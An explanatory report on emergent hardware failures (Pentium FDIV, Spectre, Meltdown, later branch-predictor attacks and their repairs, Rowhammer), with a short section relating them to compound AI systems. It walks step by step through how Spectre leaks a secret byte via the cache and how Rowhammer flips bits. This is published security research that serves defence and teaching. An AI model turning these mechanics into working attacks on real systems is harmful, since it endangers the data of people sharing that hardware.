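# Emergent failures in computer hardware and what they teach about finding failures in AI systems

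## What is an emergent failure in a computer?

An emergent failure is a failure of a whole system whose parts each meet their own specifications. The system lacks a property it should have, such as keeping one user's data away from another user, but an engineer who inspects the parts one by one finds nothing wrong. The best-known examples in computing are Spectre, Meltdown and Rowhammer. Spectre and Meltdown, which became public in January 2018, are two ways of reading secret data out of a processor. Rowhammer, which researchers described in 2014, is a way of corrupting data in memory chips. All three result from techniques that had made computers faster or cheaper for decades.

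Paul Kocher, one of the discoverers of Spectre, told the historian Jeffrey Yost that engineers understand each of the components involved well, and that each can work as it should, but that together they form a system without the security its designers intended (*Oral History Interview with Paul Kocher*, 2023).

The word "emergent" comes from the study of complex systems, where it refers to behaviour that is "not easily predictable" from the components (Mogul, *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*). Rushby's *On Emergent Misbehavior* describes two ways a system can fail even though engineers have verified both its parts and its design. First, they may have overlooked a property that matters, and would have found the failure if they had tried to verify that property. Second, they may have overlooked an interaction. For example, they may check that parts A and B together deliver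 one property, and that A and C together deliver another. In the finished machine, some behaviour of C may still disturb the exchange between A and B, so A and B no longer deliver their property. Rushby gives this as the reason the US aviation regulator certifies only complete aircraft and engines.

Rushby is also rather sceptical of the word "emergent". A traffic jam looks emergent until someone adds to the model the rule that fast cars cannot overtake slow ones in heavy traffic. The jam then follows from the rules. On this view, "emergent" describes the engineers' knowledge more than the machine.

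An emergent failure is an accident that comes from components that are all in working order, so the term doesn't cover every accident in a complicated system. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable wherever parts interact in unexpected ways and depend tightly on one another. He was mostly thinking of several breakdowns combining. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that accidents can also happen when no component has broken down.

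### An ordinary defect: the Pentium division error

Most computer faults are simpler than emergent failures. In 1993 Intel released the Pentium processor, which divided numbers by a faster method than its predecessor. The method resembles long division on paper, except that it works in base four and allows negative digits. At each step the circuit uses the first few bits of the divisor and of the current remainder to look up the next digit of the answer, from −2 to 2, in a table of 2,048 cells. If a digit is slightly too large, a negative digit at the next step corrects for it, but a badly wrong digit makes the final answer wrong.

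Some cells in the table that should have held 2 held 0. Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, read the table off the chip under a microscope and counted 16 such cells. Five cause wrong answers, and the other 11 never affect a result. Only about one random division in 9 billion reaches one of those five cells, because of how another circuit feeds the table. The resulting error is usually in the ninth or tenth decimal digit.

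Intel found the problem in its tests in May 1994 and quietly corrected later chips. That October, Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor working on prime numbers, noticed wrong results and told others. Intel at first replaced chips only for customers who could show that they needed the accuracy. After weeks of bad publicity, it offered everyone a replacement, at a cost of $475 million.

The cause is still in dispute. Intel blamed a script that left out entries when it loaded the table, but Shirriff thinks the mistake was mathematical. The circuit that feeds the table drops the low-order bits before it adds, so a lookup can land one cell too low, and the designers have to move some of the table's boundaries to allow for this. Shirriff thinks they moved one boundary that they should have left alone. Papers of the time had already described the effect of dropping these bits.

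Even this failure involved two parts, a table and an adder, but it was an ordinary defect. The table's correct contents could be worked out from published mathematics, and anyone who knows the method can point to the five cells and say what belongs in them. Intel fixed it by changing only the table, filling every unused cell with 2. The error was also easy to demonstrate, because the same two numbers gave the same wrong answer every time, while older computers gave the right one.

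Spectre exploits a feature that works as designed, so there is no such cell to correct. Kocher said at a 2018 workshop that it is not really a "bug" in the usual sense, as the National Academies' *Workshop Context and the Story of Spectre* records. The trouble is in the design, which leaves unclear what hardware must guarantee to software.

### What hardware owes to software

A processor's architecture, or instruction set, is the behaviour that the manufacturer guarantees to programs. It defines which instructions exist and what each does to memory and to the registers, the few slots that hold the numbers the processor is working on. The microarchitecture is the machinery inside the chip that produces this behaviour quickly. Programs written for one architecture run on many chips, old and new, with very different microarchitectures.

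The guarantee does not cover timing. *Micro-architectural & Architectural Implications of Meltdown & Spectre* (Hill, 2019) defines architecture as "the timing-independent functional behavior of a computer", a convention that goes back to IBM's System/360 of 1964. If a program adds two numbers, the architecture specifies the sum and where it goes, but not how long the addition takes. This lets designers rebuild the inside of a chip without breaking any software.

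It also means that a computer can be correct by the definition and still leak protected information through its timing, which is the possibility Hill raises. A side channel is a route like this, through timing, power use or some other effect that the specification leaves out. Rushby's point about knowledge applies here. If the specification had limited what a chip may reveal through timing, a leak would violate it, and engineers could have tested for one.

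### Caches, guesses and discarded work

Kocher told the workshop that processors went from 33 million clock cycles per second in 1990 to more than 4 billion by about 2004. Clock speeds then rose much more slowly, and designers turned to getting more done per cycle. Their largest obstacle was slow memory. A read from main memory takes several hundred cycles, during which a simple processor does nothing.

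The remedy is the cache, a small, fast store on the chip that holds recently used data. It works because programs use a small part of their data very often; according to Kocher, caching that part improves performance by a factor of 100 or more. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual arrangement. The cache holds data in blocks called lines, typically of 64 or 128 bytes. A modern Intel processor has three levels of cache, each larger and slower than the one before. Each core, or separate processing unit on the chip, has its own first and second levels, and all the cores share the third. When a program needs data, the processor checks each level in turn and goes to main memory only if none has a copy. It keeps a copy of whatever it fetches in case the program needs it again.

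A program can find out whether data is in the cache by timing how long it takes to read, even if no instruction reports what the cache contains. Reads are faster when the data is already in the cache.

Processors also avoid waiting by running instructions out of order. If one instruction needs a value that has not arrived, later instructions that do not depend on it can run first. Their results wait in a queue called the reorder buffer. The processor then makes the results final, or "retires" them, in program order, so the program's results are the same as if the instructions had run in sequence.

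A harder case is the branch, a point where a value determines which path the program takes. A banking program, for example, might approve a payment only if the balance covers it. If the balance has not yet arrived from main memory, the processor cannot yet determine which instructions come next. It therefore predicts the path from a record of how recent branches turned out, saves a checkpoint of its registers, and continues along that path. This is called speculative execution. If the prediction was right, the processor has done useful work during the delay. Otherwise, it discards the work, restores the checkpoint and takes the other path. Instructions whose results are discarded in this way are called transient.

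The processor has still met its architectural specification, because registers and memory end up exactly as if the wrong path had never run. Kocher and colleagues note that people had therefore assumed wrong guesses did not affect security. But restoring the checkpoint does not remove the traces that transient instructions leave in the microarchitecture, and Spectre and Meltdown both depend on those traces.

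### How programs share a memory

Those traces matter because the same computer often runs programs from people who don't know each other. A processor in a data centre may run programs for many customers, and a laptop runs code from every web page its owner opens. The operating system has to keep these programs out of each other's data.

A computer prevents programs from reading or changing each other's memory by giving each program its own set of addresses. The operating system keeps a table for each program that translates these addresses into physical locations in memory, block by block, and the processor applies the table to every read and write. Unless two programs share memory on purpose, neither program's table has an entry for the other's data, so neither can reach it. Each entry also sets permissions. Memory that belongs to the kernel, the core of the operating system, is closed to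 ordinary programs, and if one tries to read it, the processor stops the instruction and hands control to the kernel.

Software at every level relies on this separation and has little means of checking it. Fred Schneider of Cornell University, who opened the 2018 workshop, said that the security of each layer of a computer depends on assumptions about what the layers below it allow and forbid. If a lower layer violates an assumption only briefly, software in the layers above may be practically unable to detect it.

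One such assumption is that a bit stays as written until a program changes it. Main memory must constantly rewrite its bits for this to hold. It consists of dynamic memory chips, which store each bit as a small electric charge in a capacitor, with a transistor as the switch. Each capacitor and its transistor form a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. To read any cell, the chip connects the whole row to circuits that sense the charges. This drains the cells, so the same circuits then write the charges back.

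Memory cells leak charge even when nobody reads them, so the computer must refresh every row by reading it and restoring its charges, typically once every 64 milliseconds. Manufacturers have made memory cheaper by packing in more and smaller cells, which hold less charge and sit closer together. This crowding causes Rowhammer, in which repeated access to one row can flip bits in nearby rows, including rows that the program has no permission to access.

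### Three ways of looking for failures

People search for such flaws by three broad methods. One is red-teaming, in which people, or AI systems acting for them, try to make a system fail. They don't need to decide in advance what a failure will look like, but what they find depends heavily on who they are and what they know.

Fuzzing relies on volume instead of ingenuity. A program generates a very large number of inputs, runs the system on each, and checks every run against an oracle, which is a rule for deciding whether something has gone wrong. Andreas Kaiser ran a simple forerunner of this during the Pentium affair. According to *Undocumented Corner*, a 1995 column in the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's*, he let a computer calculate reciprocals of random numbers for a day, about 25 billion in all, and published 23 that came out wrong. His oracle was easy to define because a division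 has one right answer. But checking only the answers would not reveal that a processor leaks secrets through timing, because its answers are right.

In formal modelling, researchers describe a system mathematically and then either prove that it has a stated property or search for a case in which it does not. After the Pentium error, the computer scientist Randal Bryant showed how to check a division table this way, by testing whether the remainder always stays within the bounds that the division method requires. Deciding what to include in the model is difficult. *An abstract semantics of speculative execution for reasoning about security vulnerabilities* (2020) models the behaviour behind Spectre. It has to include the cache, because a model without one could not show the leak, and it has to describe the cache in enough detail to capture the effects of speculation without making the model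 unmanageable to reason about.

### Assemblies of AI models

AI products are now assemblies too. A language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to continue a sequence of words, which lets it answer questions or write code. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model from the system around it. For example, GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other software. An agent is a language model that repeatedly plans, acts through tools such as a web browser, and uses the results to choose its next step. The broader term, compound AI system, comes from *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024), a post by researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere, which reported that the best results increasingly came from systems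 with several components rather than from a single model. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) writes such a system as *f*(*L*, *C*, *D*), where *L* is the set of language models, *C* is the other components, such as search tools and memory, and *D* is the design that connects them, which remains untested if everything in *L* and *C* is only tested separately.

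In both hardware and AI, the number of possible connections grows faster than the number of parts. Kocher told Yost that doubling the number of components roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Ten parts form 45 pairs, for example, and twenty form 190. Some failures, like the one in Rushby's example of A, B and C, appear only when three parts are present. Nobody can examine every combination, and examining each part alone will not reveal a failure that lies in no single part.

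## How did speculation and caching combine into Spectre and Meltdown?

A Spectre attack needs a branch predictor, a cache, a way to measure time, and hardware that runs instructions ahead of time. None of these malfunctions. The attacker only gets them to act in a particular order that leaks a program's secret to another program that isn't entitled to it.

### One secret byte, step by step

Suppose a program holds a list of sixteen items and looks them up by number on request. A number above sixteen would point past the end of the list, into memory that holds other things, such as an encryption key. The program correctly checks for this and reads the list only if the number is in range. An attacker who wants the key can send requests to the program and run code on the same processor.

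The attacker begins with ordinary requests, in which every number is in range. The check gives the same result each time, so the branch predictor starts to predict that result, as designed.

Then the attacker supplies a number far out of range. To check it, the processor needs the length of the list, which it may have to fetch from main memory. To avoid sitting idle during the fetch, the processor executes speculatively. It follows the prediction, treats the number as valid and reads the list at that position.

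The transient instructions now read past the end of the list and reach one byte of the key. Memory protection correctly allows this, because the program may read its own key. Kocher and colleagues point out that Spectre relies only on reads that the victim could make normally. Only the software's range check forbids this particular read, and the processor has not finished evaluating that check.

Programs often use one value to look up another, as when a colour number selects an entry in a table of colours. If this program does so, the secret byte is used as the lookup value and determines which location in the second table the processor fetches. The cache keeps a copy, as it is meant to. When the length of the list arrives moments later, the processor finds that the guess was wrong and restores its registers from the checkpoint, but the copy stays in the cache.

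The attacker still has to find out which location the processor fetched. A byte has 256 possible values, from 0 to 255, so the processor could have fetched any of 256 locations in the second table, each in a different cache line. None of them was in the cache before the fetch, and now only one is, so when the attacker reads all 256 and times each read, one is fast and the rest are slow. If the fast one is number 75, the secret byte was 75, the usual code for the letter K. The cache has again worked as designed. The attacker repeats the process for the next byte, usually with several attempts at each because the timings are noisy.

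This version assumes that the attacker can read the second table. Kocher and colleagues also describe attacks that work without this access. For example, the attacker can send the victim a valid request afterwards and time the response.

### Spectre v2 and the 2018 tests

The range check is a branch with two outcomes. Programs also contain indirect branches, which can lead to many destinations, such as when a program calls the routine that suits the kind of file it has opened. While the processor waits for the destination, it predicts one from a table of recent destinations. In the chips that Kocher and colleagues tested, this table identified a branch by only part of its address and did not record which program had made an entry. An attacker's program could therefore make entries that the processor would use to predict the victim program's branches.

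The attacker uses such an entry to make the victim speculatively run a fragment of its code that happens to fetch a memory location that depends on a secret. Researchers call this Spectre v2, and the attack on range checks Spectre v1. Spectre v2 needs a suitable fragment somewhere in the victim's memory, but it doesn't need a range check. Even a very simple Windows program loads several megabytes of shared code in which the attacker can look for a fragment.

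Kocher and colleagues confirmed Spectre on three generations of Intel processors (Ivy Bridge, Haswell and Skylake), on AMD's Ryzen, and on several Arm-based phone chips from Samsung and Qualcomm. Their unoptimized demonstration of Spectre v1 read about 10 kilobytes per second on a Haswell tablet, fast enough to read a 32-byte encryption key in about three thousandths of a second. On the same tablet, the processor could run up to 188 simple instructions between the undecided check and the read that leaked the secret. They tested Spectre v2 less widely. They used it to read the memory of another Windows program, but had not tested it against the kernel.

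The researchers also wrote a version of the attack in JavaScript, the language of web pages, which read private memory from the Chrome process running it. Chrome's developers had already made the browser's clock less precise to hinder timing attacks, but the researchers built a more precise clock from a feature that lets a web page run two tasks at once. Removing something an attack depends on is harder than it looks if another feature can replace it.

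### Meltdown and the late permission check

Meltdown reads the cache in the same way but does not need a trained predictor. An ordinary program tries to read kernel memory, which its address table marks as off-limits. The processor runs later instructions out of order, so before it acts on the failed permission check, it has already passed them the forbidden value, and they have fetched a memory location that depends on that value. The processor then discards their results and reports the violation to the kernel, but the fetched location stays in the cache.

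This makes Meltdown simpler to use than Spectre, since the attacker doesn't have to find suitable code in a victim or make the victim run it. Meltdown was also simpler to block. Operating systems adopted a patch called KAISER, which removes nearly all of the kernel's entries from a program's address table while the program runs, so the program has no usable kernel address to read from. KAISER does not protect against Spectre.

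Whether Meltdown is an emergent failure depends on which specification we use to judge the permission check. The architecture requires the forbidden instruction to fail and the program to receive nothing from it. Intel's chips met that requirement, because the secret never appeared in any register after the processor had discarded the transient work. The leak also needs the cache and out-of-order execution, which were both working normally. On this reading, Meltdown fits the definition of an emergent failure as well as Spectre does.

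The main argument against this is that AMD's chips also had caches and ran instructions out of order, yet they were vulnerable only to Spectre, not Meltdown. Besides caching and out-of-order execution, Meltdown requires a particular design decision, which is to let later instructions use data before the permission check has taken effect. Kocher and colleagues described Meltdown as exploiting a privilege escalation vulnerability "specific to Intel processors". An engineer can identify that decision, just as one can identify the five wrong cells in the Pentium's division table, and can reverse it in a new chip while keeping both speculation and caching.

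Meltdown is probably best described as a design error that the specification failed to forbid. Comparing Intel's chips with their architecture would not have exposed either Meltdown or Spectre. For Meltdown, the specification lacked a simple rule that no instruction may use the result of a read until the permission check has passed. Spectre is harder to prevent without losing performance, because its read passes the permission check. A designer could forbid every speculative read that might turn out to be unwanted, but that would give up much of the benefit of speculation.

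### Repairs that needed repairs

Programmers can block Spectre v1 by placing a barrier after a sensitive check, so that the processor waits for its result. They can also mask the index so that a wrong guess cannot take the read out of range. Both methods protect one check at a time, so programmers have to find each check that needs protection.

Spectre v2 has led to a longer series of repairs, which *TONTOU*, a 2026 paper by Trujillo and Yan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), lists in order. Many of them involve the return predictor. When a program calls a routine, the processor records on a small stack where the program should resume. When the routine ends, the processor uses the top entry to predict the return. An early software repair, retpoline, turned indirect branches into returns and put a harmless entry on the stack first, so that a wrong guess would lead nowhere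 useful to an attacker.

The Retbleed attack then showed that returns were not safe either. On Intel chips, an attacker could exploit the return stack running out of entries. AMD chips could predict a return from the table of branch destinations, which an attacker could still influence. AMD's next repair sent all the kernel's returns through a single return instruction and cleaned that instruction's entry in the table each time the processor entered the kernel. But researchers discovered that a processor can predict a branch at an address that contains no branch. The Inception attack used these phantom predictions to put false entries on the return stack, which defeated the repair. AMD then moved to a sequence called Safe RET, in which the kernel puts a harmless entry on top of the stack by making an extra call just before each return.

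Every repair in this series closed a known attack route, but also made security depend on a component or timing detail that had previously mattered only for speed.

#### Isolation in hardware

Newer processors keep the predictions of ordinary programs apart from those of the kernel. Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi (2025), in *Branch Privilege Injection*, found a gap in this separation on all recent Intel processors. The predictor labels each prediction with a privilege level, but its updates arrive slightly late. If the processor enters the kernel before an update arrives, a prediction from an ordinary program can get the kernel's label. The researchers used this to read arbitrary kernel memory on up-to-date Linux systems across six generations of Intel chips. On Intel's Raptor Cove core they reached 5.6 kibibytes per second, more than half the speed of the original Spectre demonstration, even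 after seven years of repairs.

Intel responded with an update to its microcode, low-level processor instructions that the manufacturer can change after sale. CyberInsider reported that the AMD and Arm chips the team tested did not have the flaw. Branch privilege injection is closer to an ordinary defect than to an emergent failure, because the hardware was supposed to restrict each prediction to its own privilege level and Intel's chips sometimes failed to.

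In 2025, *Training Solo*, a paper from the VUSec group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, showed that an attacker can get past even perfect isolation by inducing the kernel to train the predictor against itself. All the training then happens on the protected side, so there is nothing for the isolation to separate. The repair did what its designers had specified, but they had specified the wrong property because they assumed that harmful training must come from outside.

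Cloud companies run customers' virtual machines, known as guests, with the help of ordinary programs on the host computer. The boundary between guests and these programs turned out to have less protection than the one around the kernel. An ETH team found that a malicious guest could steer predictions in such a program and read its memory at 32 bytes per second on AMD's Zen 4, exposing disk encryption keys, according to the abstract that Semiconductor Engineering (2025) published. The attack, VMScape, worked on an unmodified copy of QEMU, a widely used program for running virtual machines.

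#### Interrupt injection

Safe RET leaves a gap of a few instructions between the extra call and the return it protects, and it is secure only if nothing disturbs the return stack during that gap. A processor can receive an interrupt at almost any moment, so this assumption was less safe than it looked from the few, fixed instructions in the gap. An interrupt is a signal, for example from a timer, that makes the processor suspend its current work and run a short kernel routine called a handler.

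Trujillo and Yan showed that an ordinary program can set a timer to go off while the kernel is busy, and that some of the interrupts arrive during the gap in Safe RET. While the handler runs, they use Inception to put false entries back on the return stack. When the kernel resumes in the middle of Safe RET, the processor predicts the return from a false entry. People had generally considered interrupts harmless here, at worst a source of noise, because the handler is the kernel's own code. The timer, the handler and Safe RET each do what they should, so this attack, called interrupt injection, is an emergent failure in the strict sense, and Safe RET is itself a repair for an earlier emergent failure.

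The attack is slow and rather fragile. On an AMD Zen 2 computer with the latest default protections, it leaked 5.47 bytes per second with 91.97% accuracy. Only 5% to 12% of the interrupts landed in Safe RET, so the researchers ran the attack on all eight cores at once. Linux places the kernel at a random location in memory each time it starts, so they first had to find it, which took a median of about nine minutes. In a separate test, they looked for the file that holds the administrator's password in scrambled form and found it in 5 of 10 attempts, which took 18 minutes on average.

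The manufacturers disagreed about who was responsible. AMD's *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026) lists chips from Zen 1 to Zen 4 as affected, although nobody has demonstrated the attack on Zen 3 or Zen 4. It attributes the weakness to the way Linux implements Safe RET, which is fair but incomplete, since Linux needs Safe RET only because of how AMD's predictors behave. Two AMD engineers wrote the Linux fix, which The Hacker News (2026) dates to June 2. If an interrupt arrives during Safe RET, the kernel now sets its registers as though the sequence had finished and avoids a return instruction afterwards.

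Intel plans no new guidance. Its *TONTOU* (2026) relates the technique to attacks that Intel's existing guidance covers. Trujillo and Yan object that the guidance does not mention interrupts and that Linux's default protections do not stop them. On Intel chips, however, they demonstrated only wrong predictions in their own test module, not a complete theft of data. Arm told them that it does not actively protect against this type of leak.

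Trujillo and Yan expect an obvious repair for Intel's chips to help the attacker on older ones. The interrupt alters the record of recent branches that the predictor uses, so the kernel could clear that record again before resuming. The record would then be identical after every interrupt, which would make the wrong prediction more reliable.

#### Branch Target Reuse

In September 2026 the Amsterdam group published another combination, this time involving just-in-time compilers, which translate a program into machine instructions while it runs. Browsers use one to speed up web pages, and the Linux kernel uses one for small filters that ordinary programs may supply. When a piece of code is no longer needed, the compiler frees its memory and later puts different code there.

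When new code replaces old code in memory, the processor ensures that it never ultimately executes the old instructions. VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) explains that the processor does not necessarily erase its predictions about the old code. An out-of-date prediction can send it speculatively into the new code at a point where no program was meant to enter. An attacker may be able to use this to skip a safety check or make the processor interpret data as instructions. Reusing memory is normally good practice, and an out-of-date prediction normally causes only a short delay.

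VUSec built two complete attacks on the Linux kernel. One leaked 8 bytes per second on a modern Intel processor with all enabled protections in place. OpenNET's *BTR* (2026) gives the test system as Ubuntu 24.04 in its default configuration and says this rate is enough to extract the administrator's scrambled password in three to five minutes. VUSec only partly demonstrated an attack in Firefox's JavaScript engine. It estimated a leak of tens of bytes per second, but a working browser attack would need more research. In GraalVM, Oracle's system for running programs in several languages, the researchers could jump past a protective masking step, but the system's background activity happened to erase the predictions before they could use them. VUSec does not think this obstacle is fundamental.

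The processor manufacturers argued that they already supply the necessary mechanism and that software should use it. Linux now issues a barrier that discards old branch predictions when a new filter reuses an earlier filter's memory. In *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation*, Wikner (2024) described how faulty microcode in two Intel core designs let some return predictions survive this barrier, and built an attack that crossed from one program to another. This was also an ordinary defect, because the barrier's specification was clear and the microcode did not meet it.

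The repairs have failed for several reasons, and only some of the failures are emergent. *SpecIBT* (2026), a paper on formally verified defences, attributes many of the successful attacks to implementation mistakes, poor compromises between security and speed, and assumptions that were unclear or too optimistic. It also notes that the defences often combine compilers, operating systems and hardware features, all of which are hard to get right. Each added defence has to be checked both on its own and together with the others.

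### The same flaw in RISC-V chips

Spectre also affects a newer family of chips, those built on RISC-V, an open instruction set that any company may use to design a processor. This suggests that Spectre did not come only from mistakes at a few manufacturers. In August 2026, *Spectre on RISC-V Silicon* (2026) reported tests of all the commercially available RISC-V processors that run instructions out of order: SiFive's P550 and T-Head's C910 and C920. All were vulnerable to a range of Spectre attacks, although many people had thought commercial RISC-V chips too simple to be vulnerable. The paper also reported the first Spectre attack to read arbitrary kernel memory on real RISC-V hardware.

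This is good evidence that Spectre results from combining speculation with caching rather than from a particular circuit design. In 2018, Meltdown did seem to depend on the design, because one manufacturer's chips had the flaw and a competitor's did not.

The RISC-V chips also reached the market without most of the repairs that Intel, AMD and Arm systems had accumulated since 2018. Compilers, operating systems and applications largely lacked protections, and the instruction set had no dedicated instruction to halt speculation. As a stopgap, the researchers measured which existing instructions happened to halt it on the chips they tested. They also sent patches to the Linux developers, who accepted several.

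### What the repairs cost, and whether anyone uses the attacks

Repairs vary greatly in how much they slow a processor. Intel's *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025) reports that the effect of the microcode update for that flaw on standard benchmarks was within normal variation between runs. heise online's *Intel*, a news report on the same flaw, gives a slowdown of 2.7% on Alder Lake, a generation of Intel chips from 2021. *VMScape* reports that selectively clearing the predictor causes very little slowdown in common situations. But clearing all branch predictions on every entry to the kernel, which would be a simpler alternative to Safe RET, carries what Trujillo and Yan call "a hefty performance penalty". Engineers therefore tend to choose narrow repairs that act only at dangerous moments, and these repairs depend on a correct list of those moments.

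Sometimes the safest design is too slow or inefficient to use. Cloudflare runs small programs for its customers, and it puts tens of thousands of customers in the same operating-system process because separate processes would start more slowly and be less efficient. It relies on the language engine to keep them apart. To make Spectre attacks harder, it stops the clock available to a customer's program while the program is computing, forbids parallel tasks within a program, and moves suspicious programs into their own processes.

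*A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, by two of the company's researchers, Schwarzl and Pedersen, describes how a team got past these defences on the live service, using only accounts it controlled. The clock could again be replaced. The team measured time with a server elsewhere on the network and amplified the tiny difference between a fast read and a slow one until the remote clock could register it. The system for isolating suspicious programs acted only after a program had finished, and a network connection could keep the attacking program running for hours. The attack leaked up to 12 bits per second with 99% accuracy, about 360 times as fast as an earlier attack on the same service. Cloudflare has since blocked it, partly with a processor feature that gives customers' memory separate hardware locks.

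There is no public evidence that criminals or spies have used any of these attacks. Intel said in May 2025 that it knew of no real-world exploits of transient execution flaws (Claburn, 2025), and Cloudflare found no sign of any on its service over three years. One likely reason is that an attacker who can already run code on a computer usually has easier ways to steal data than reading it at a few bytes per second. But such an attack leaves registers and memory as they should be, so investigators would have little to find afterwards. Cloudflare's system for detecting Spectre had also failed to flag the researchers' own attack.

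## How did the physics of memory become a security flaw?

Spectre and Meltdown let a program read data it isn't allowed to access. Rowhammer lets a program change such data by exploiting a flaw in the memory chips.

### Why a busy row disturbs its neighbours

Each row of memory cells has its own wire, called the wordline. The chip opens a row by raising the voltage on this wire, which switches on every transistor in the row, and closes the row by lowering the voltage. Engineers call each opening an activation.

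*Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, the 2014 study by Kim, Daly and colleagues that brought Rowhammer to wide attention, gives three reasons why denser chips are more prone to disturbance. Their cells hold less charge and sit closer together. Smaller parts also vary more, so more cells are unusually sensitive to the electric and magnetic fields of their neighbours. When a wordline switches on and off many times, some cells in nearby rows leak charge much faster than usual.

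How the charge escapes is less certain. The voltage changes may partly switch on the transistors in the next row, speed up the flow of charge through unintended connections between cells, or, over hundreds of hours, cause permanent damage. Kim and colleagues offered these as hypotheses because they had not examined the chips at the level of individual devices, but at least one major manufacturer confirmed them as possible causes.

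Refresh normally hides the leak. A single activation drains very little charge, and each refresh restores the cell to full charge, so the losses matter only if they grow large enough within one refresh interval to change the value read. If they do, the next refresh makes the error permanent by reading the wrong value and writing it back at full strength. Caches also help hide the problem, because repeated reads of the same data rarely reach main memory.

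Whether refresh comes often enough is a matter of arithmetic. In DDR3, the standard for the memory that Kim and colleagues tested, the refresh interval is the usual 64 milliseconds. Opening and closing a row takes about 50 nanoseconds, and most of the tests allowed 55. The refresh commands themselves use up some of the interval, 8,192 of them at 160 nanoseconds each. The number of activations that fit into the rest is

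(64 ms − 8,192 × 160 ns) ÷ 55 ns ≈ 1.14 million.

As few as 139,000 activations of a row could flip a bit, and a program could make about eight times that many before the next refresh restored the cells' charge.

### The 2014 tests

Researchers have little control over when an ordinary computer sends commands to its memory chips. To time every command exactly, Kim and colleagues of Carnegie Mellon University and Intel Labs built test equipment from eight boards with reprogrammable chips. They kept the boards in a heated chamber at about 50°C and tested 129 memory modules, the small circuit boards that plug into a computer. The modules carried 972 chips from three manufacturers.

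The researchers found errors in 110 of the 129 modules. Most of the 19 without errors were the oldest from each manufacturer, and every module from 2012 and 2013 was vulnerable. The errors began rather abruptly, in mid-2010 for one manufacturer and in the middle or second half of 2011 for the other two. The markings on the chips changed around the same time, so they concluded that the manufacturers had probably moved to a denser production process. Error counts tended to jump with a new process and then decline, perhaps as the manufacturer refined it. In the worst case, one in 1,700 cells could flip.

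The researchers also reproduced the effect on ordinary computers. A program without special privileges, which only read from memory, flipped more than 16,000 bits in a two-gigabyte module on each of three Intel processors. On an AMD processor, which accessed memory about half as fast, it flipped 59. The effect breaks two basic properties of memory, that reading should change nothing and that writing should change only the address being written.

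Rowhammer fits the definition of an emergent failure less neatly than Spectre does, because the chips arguably broke their specification. The DDR3 standard guarantees that a cell will hold its charge for 64 milliseconds, and a disturbed cell does not. But most of the vulnerable cells would have passed a test of how long they hold their charge undisturbed, and failed only because of activity in a nearby row. They were mostly not the cells that leaked fastest on their own. Kim and colleagues left three modules without refresh for ten seconds and found about a million weak cells in each. Only 700, 220 and 19 of these also flipped when a nearby row was accessed repeatedly.

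### Why factory tests missed it

Memory manufacturers had known since the Intel 1103, the first commercial chip of this kind, that cells can disturb one another. They improved the insulation between cells and screened finished chips for errors. One production test, called "hammer", wrote to each cell a thousand times and then checked the cells nearby.

A thousand writes is less than 1% of the 139,000 activations that the most sensitive module needed. A thousand was probably still a sensible number for finding accidental errors, because ordinary programs read and write through a cache and have little reason to open one row so many times between refreshes. An attacker does have a reason, and can repeat the worst case for hours.

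Longer tests would have helped, but finding every vulnerable cell would have taken several days per module, which was impractical for manufacturers. In three modules, 73% to 78% of the vulnerable cells flipped in all ten rounds of testing, while 3% to 5% flipped in only one. The result also depended on what the other cells contained. In two of the modules, some arrangements of data produced more than ten times as many errors as filling the memory with a single value. A test that checks every cell can therefore still miss the combination of cells, contents and activity that causes a flip.

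Computer manufacturers did not close this gap. Cojocar and Leong acknowledge in the Intel article *Rowhammer* (2026) that resistance to Rowhammer has not historically been a standard part of memory validation, which traditionally included checks such as whether a computer starts with a given module. Intel itself had observed Rowhammer failures in 2012.

### From unreliable memory to a security flaw

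Kim and colleagues warned that a malicious program might use the effect to take over a computer, but they left building such an attack to others. Most people still saw Rowhammer as a reliability problem, according to the summary of the Black Hat talk *Exploiting the DRAM Rowhammer Bug to Gain Kernel Privileges* (2015). Bit flips depend partly on chance, which seems to have persuaded people that nobody could exploit them in practice.

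In March 2015, two researchers with Google's security team Project Zero showed that an attacker could exploit these bit flips. Seaborn and Dullien (2015), in *Exploiting the DRAM rowhammer bug to gain kernel privileges*, relied on the flips being repeatable. A cell that has flipped once tends to flip again, so an attacker can search for a useful one in advance. Security researchers already had some reason to expect that flips would be dangerous. A 2003 paper by Govindavajhala and Appel had explained how random memory errors could let a program escape the restricted environment in which Java programs run.

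The first of the two Project Zero demonstrations attacked Native Client, a system that let a browser run machine code from elsewhere. Native Client inspected the code before running it and rejected anything unsafe. A bit flip after the inspection could turn a safe instruction into an unsafe one, letting the program escape its restricted environment.

In the second, an ordinary Linux program gained access to all of the computer's physical memory. The operating system uses address tables to keep programs apart, and it stores those tables in the same memory chips as everything else. A flipped bit made one table entry point to the wrong physical location, which gave the program control over one of its own tables. The processor still applied the tables correctly, but they no longer contained what the operating system had written. Seaborn and Dullien point out that many layers of software security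 assume that stored data cannot change in this way.

They saw bit flips on 15 of the 29 laptops they tested. They warned that the sample was not representative and that a laptop without flips might still be unsafe. Several desktop computers showed no flips, possibly because their memory corrected the errors before anyone could see them. Google protected Native Client by forbidding an instruction that removes data from the cache, but an operating system could not stop ordinary programs from using that instruction.

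### Repairs up to DDR5

The simplest fix is to refresh the memory more often. The worst module in the 2014 tests needed a refresh every 8.2 milliseconds, and at that rate it would have spent 11% to 35% of its time refreshing, instead of the usual 1.4% to 4.5%. Manufacturers seem to have tried a smaller increase. On one laptop, Seaborn and Dullien could cause a bit flip in less than five minutes before a firmware update and in almost 40 minutes after it.

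Servers usually have error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits alongside the data. The common version corrects one wrong bit in a 64-bit word and detects two, but it may miss three. One of the modules that Kim and colleagues tested had 181,856 words with two flipped bits and 2,248 with three. Cojocar and Leong explain that engineers designed error correction for random faults, and that errors an attacker causes deliberately may not fit the same assumptions.

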